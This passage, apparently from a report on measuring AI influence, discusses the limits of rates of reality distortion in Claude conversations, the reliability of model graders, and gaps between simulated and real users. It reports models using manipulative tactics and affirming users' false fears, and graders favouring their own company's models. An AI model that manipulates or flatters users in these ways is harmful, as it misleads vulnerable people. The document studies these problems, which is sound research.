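These figures don't measure influence, because the logs don't record what would have happened without Claude. Suppose a man is already 95% sure that his neighbours are spying on him, and Claude agrees with him. If he would otherwise have talked to no one, Claude raised his certainty by at most 5 percentage points. If he would otherwise have talked to a friend who brought him down to 40%, Claude left him at least 55 points more certain than the friend would have. The transcript would be the same in both cases, and so would its rating of severe.

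The transcript still matters, because telling a frightened man that his fears are true is a bad reply whatever the baseline. But a company couldn't use the rate of such replies to work out how many people its assistant had deluded.

The figures are also rates per conversation, so they don't show how many people are affected. If severe reality distortion were equally likely in every conversation, someone who had three conversations a day would have a 56% chance of experiencing it at least once in a year. If it happened almost entirely to a small group of people in crisis, some users would experience it every week and most never would. The concentration in personal topics and among vulnerable users suggests that the second scenario is closer to the truth, but the researchers analysed each conversation separately and couldn't follow anyone over time.

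The researchers think their figures for distortion that actually happened are probably too low. Someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude, and someone who has adopted a false belief may never find out. Classification errors could instead make the counts too high, because even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when severe cases are this rare. If the classifier wrongly gave a severe rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would produce about 750 false cases among 1.5 million conversations, or about two-thirds of the 1,140 severe cases of reality distortion.

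### Can models grade models?

Language models classify the text in both benchmarks, in DeepMind's count of tactics and in the analysis of Claude's conversations. Researchers usually check a model's ratings by comparing them with people's. A common measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people mark 900 of the replies. The agreement between o3 and the average human mark was 0.58, while a typical person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. This put o3 closer to the consensus than most people were, but the consensus was weak. Its marks agreed with people's most on whether a model had left an important decision to the user (0.72) and least on whether it had encouraged learning (0.29). A better grader can't fix the low agreement on learning, because people disagree about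 what encouraging someone to learn involves.

DeepMind's grader classified clear examples of manipulative tactics with 95% accuracy. On a harder set of replies, most of them borderline, it agreed with human reviewers only 57% of the time. Experts who looked at a small number of these harder cases agreed with the grader slightly more than chance would predict (0.15) and with ordinary reviewers slightly less than chance would predict (−0.05). A different grader could therefore change both the 30.3% and 8.8% figures considerably. The gap between them is more trustworthy if the grader made similar errors in both versions.

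Graders can also favour models from their own company. Kran and colleagues found that a Gemini grader rated Gemini models' replies as less biased towards their own brand than the Claude and GPT graders did. Using three graders from different companies reduces the effect of this favouritism but does not remove it.

The classifier for Claude's conversations came within one severity level of the human rating more than 95% of the time. That is a loose standard, because there are only four levels. A classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would meet it for all but the severe ones, which matter most. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise.

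### Simulated users and short follow-ups

Simulated users are another source of error. DeepMind's researchers could measure it because they ran their policy conversations with both simulated and real people. When instructed to manipulate, the model used a manipulative tactic in 64.5% of its replies to simulated people and 30.3% of its replies to real participants. When given only a goal, it did so in 22.3% and 8.8% of replies, respectively. The researchers think real and simulated people behave differently in conversation, which changes what the model writes. As in the recommender study by Carroll and colleagues, the simulation ranked the two versions correctly but got the amounts wrong. In DeepMind's study, the simulated rates were more than twice the real ones.

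In the experiments with real people, the main results from DeepMind and from Hackenburg and colleagues come from answers that participants gave soon after talking to the model, so they don't show how long the influence lasted. If the 12.9-point shift in political views halved every week, less than one point would be left after four weeks.

Longer studies can find different effects, not just weaker ones. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute describes a month-long trial with 3,500 people. Her colleagues adjusted how strongly models sought a relationship with the user, such as by mirroring the user's emotions. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at first but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit. Over the month, people sought the AI's company more but enjoyed it less. They also became most attached to models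 that sought a relationship only moderately, so a grader that counted friendly overtures would have misidentified which model users were most attached to.
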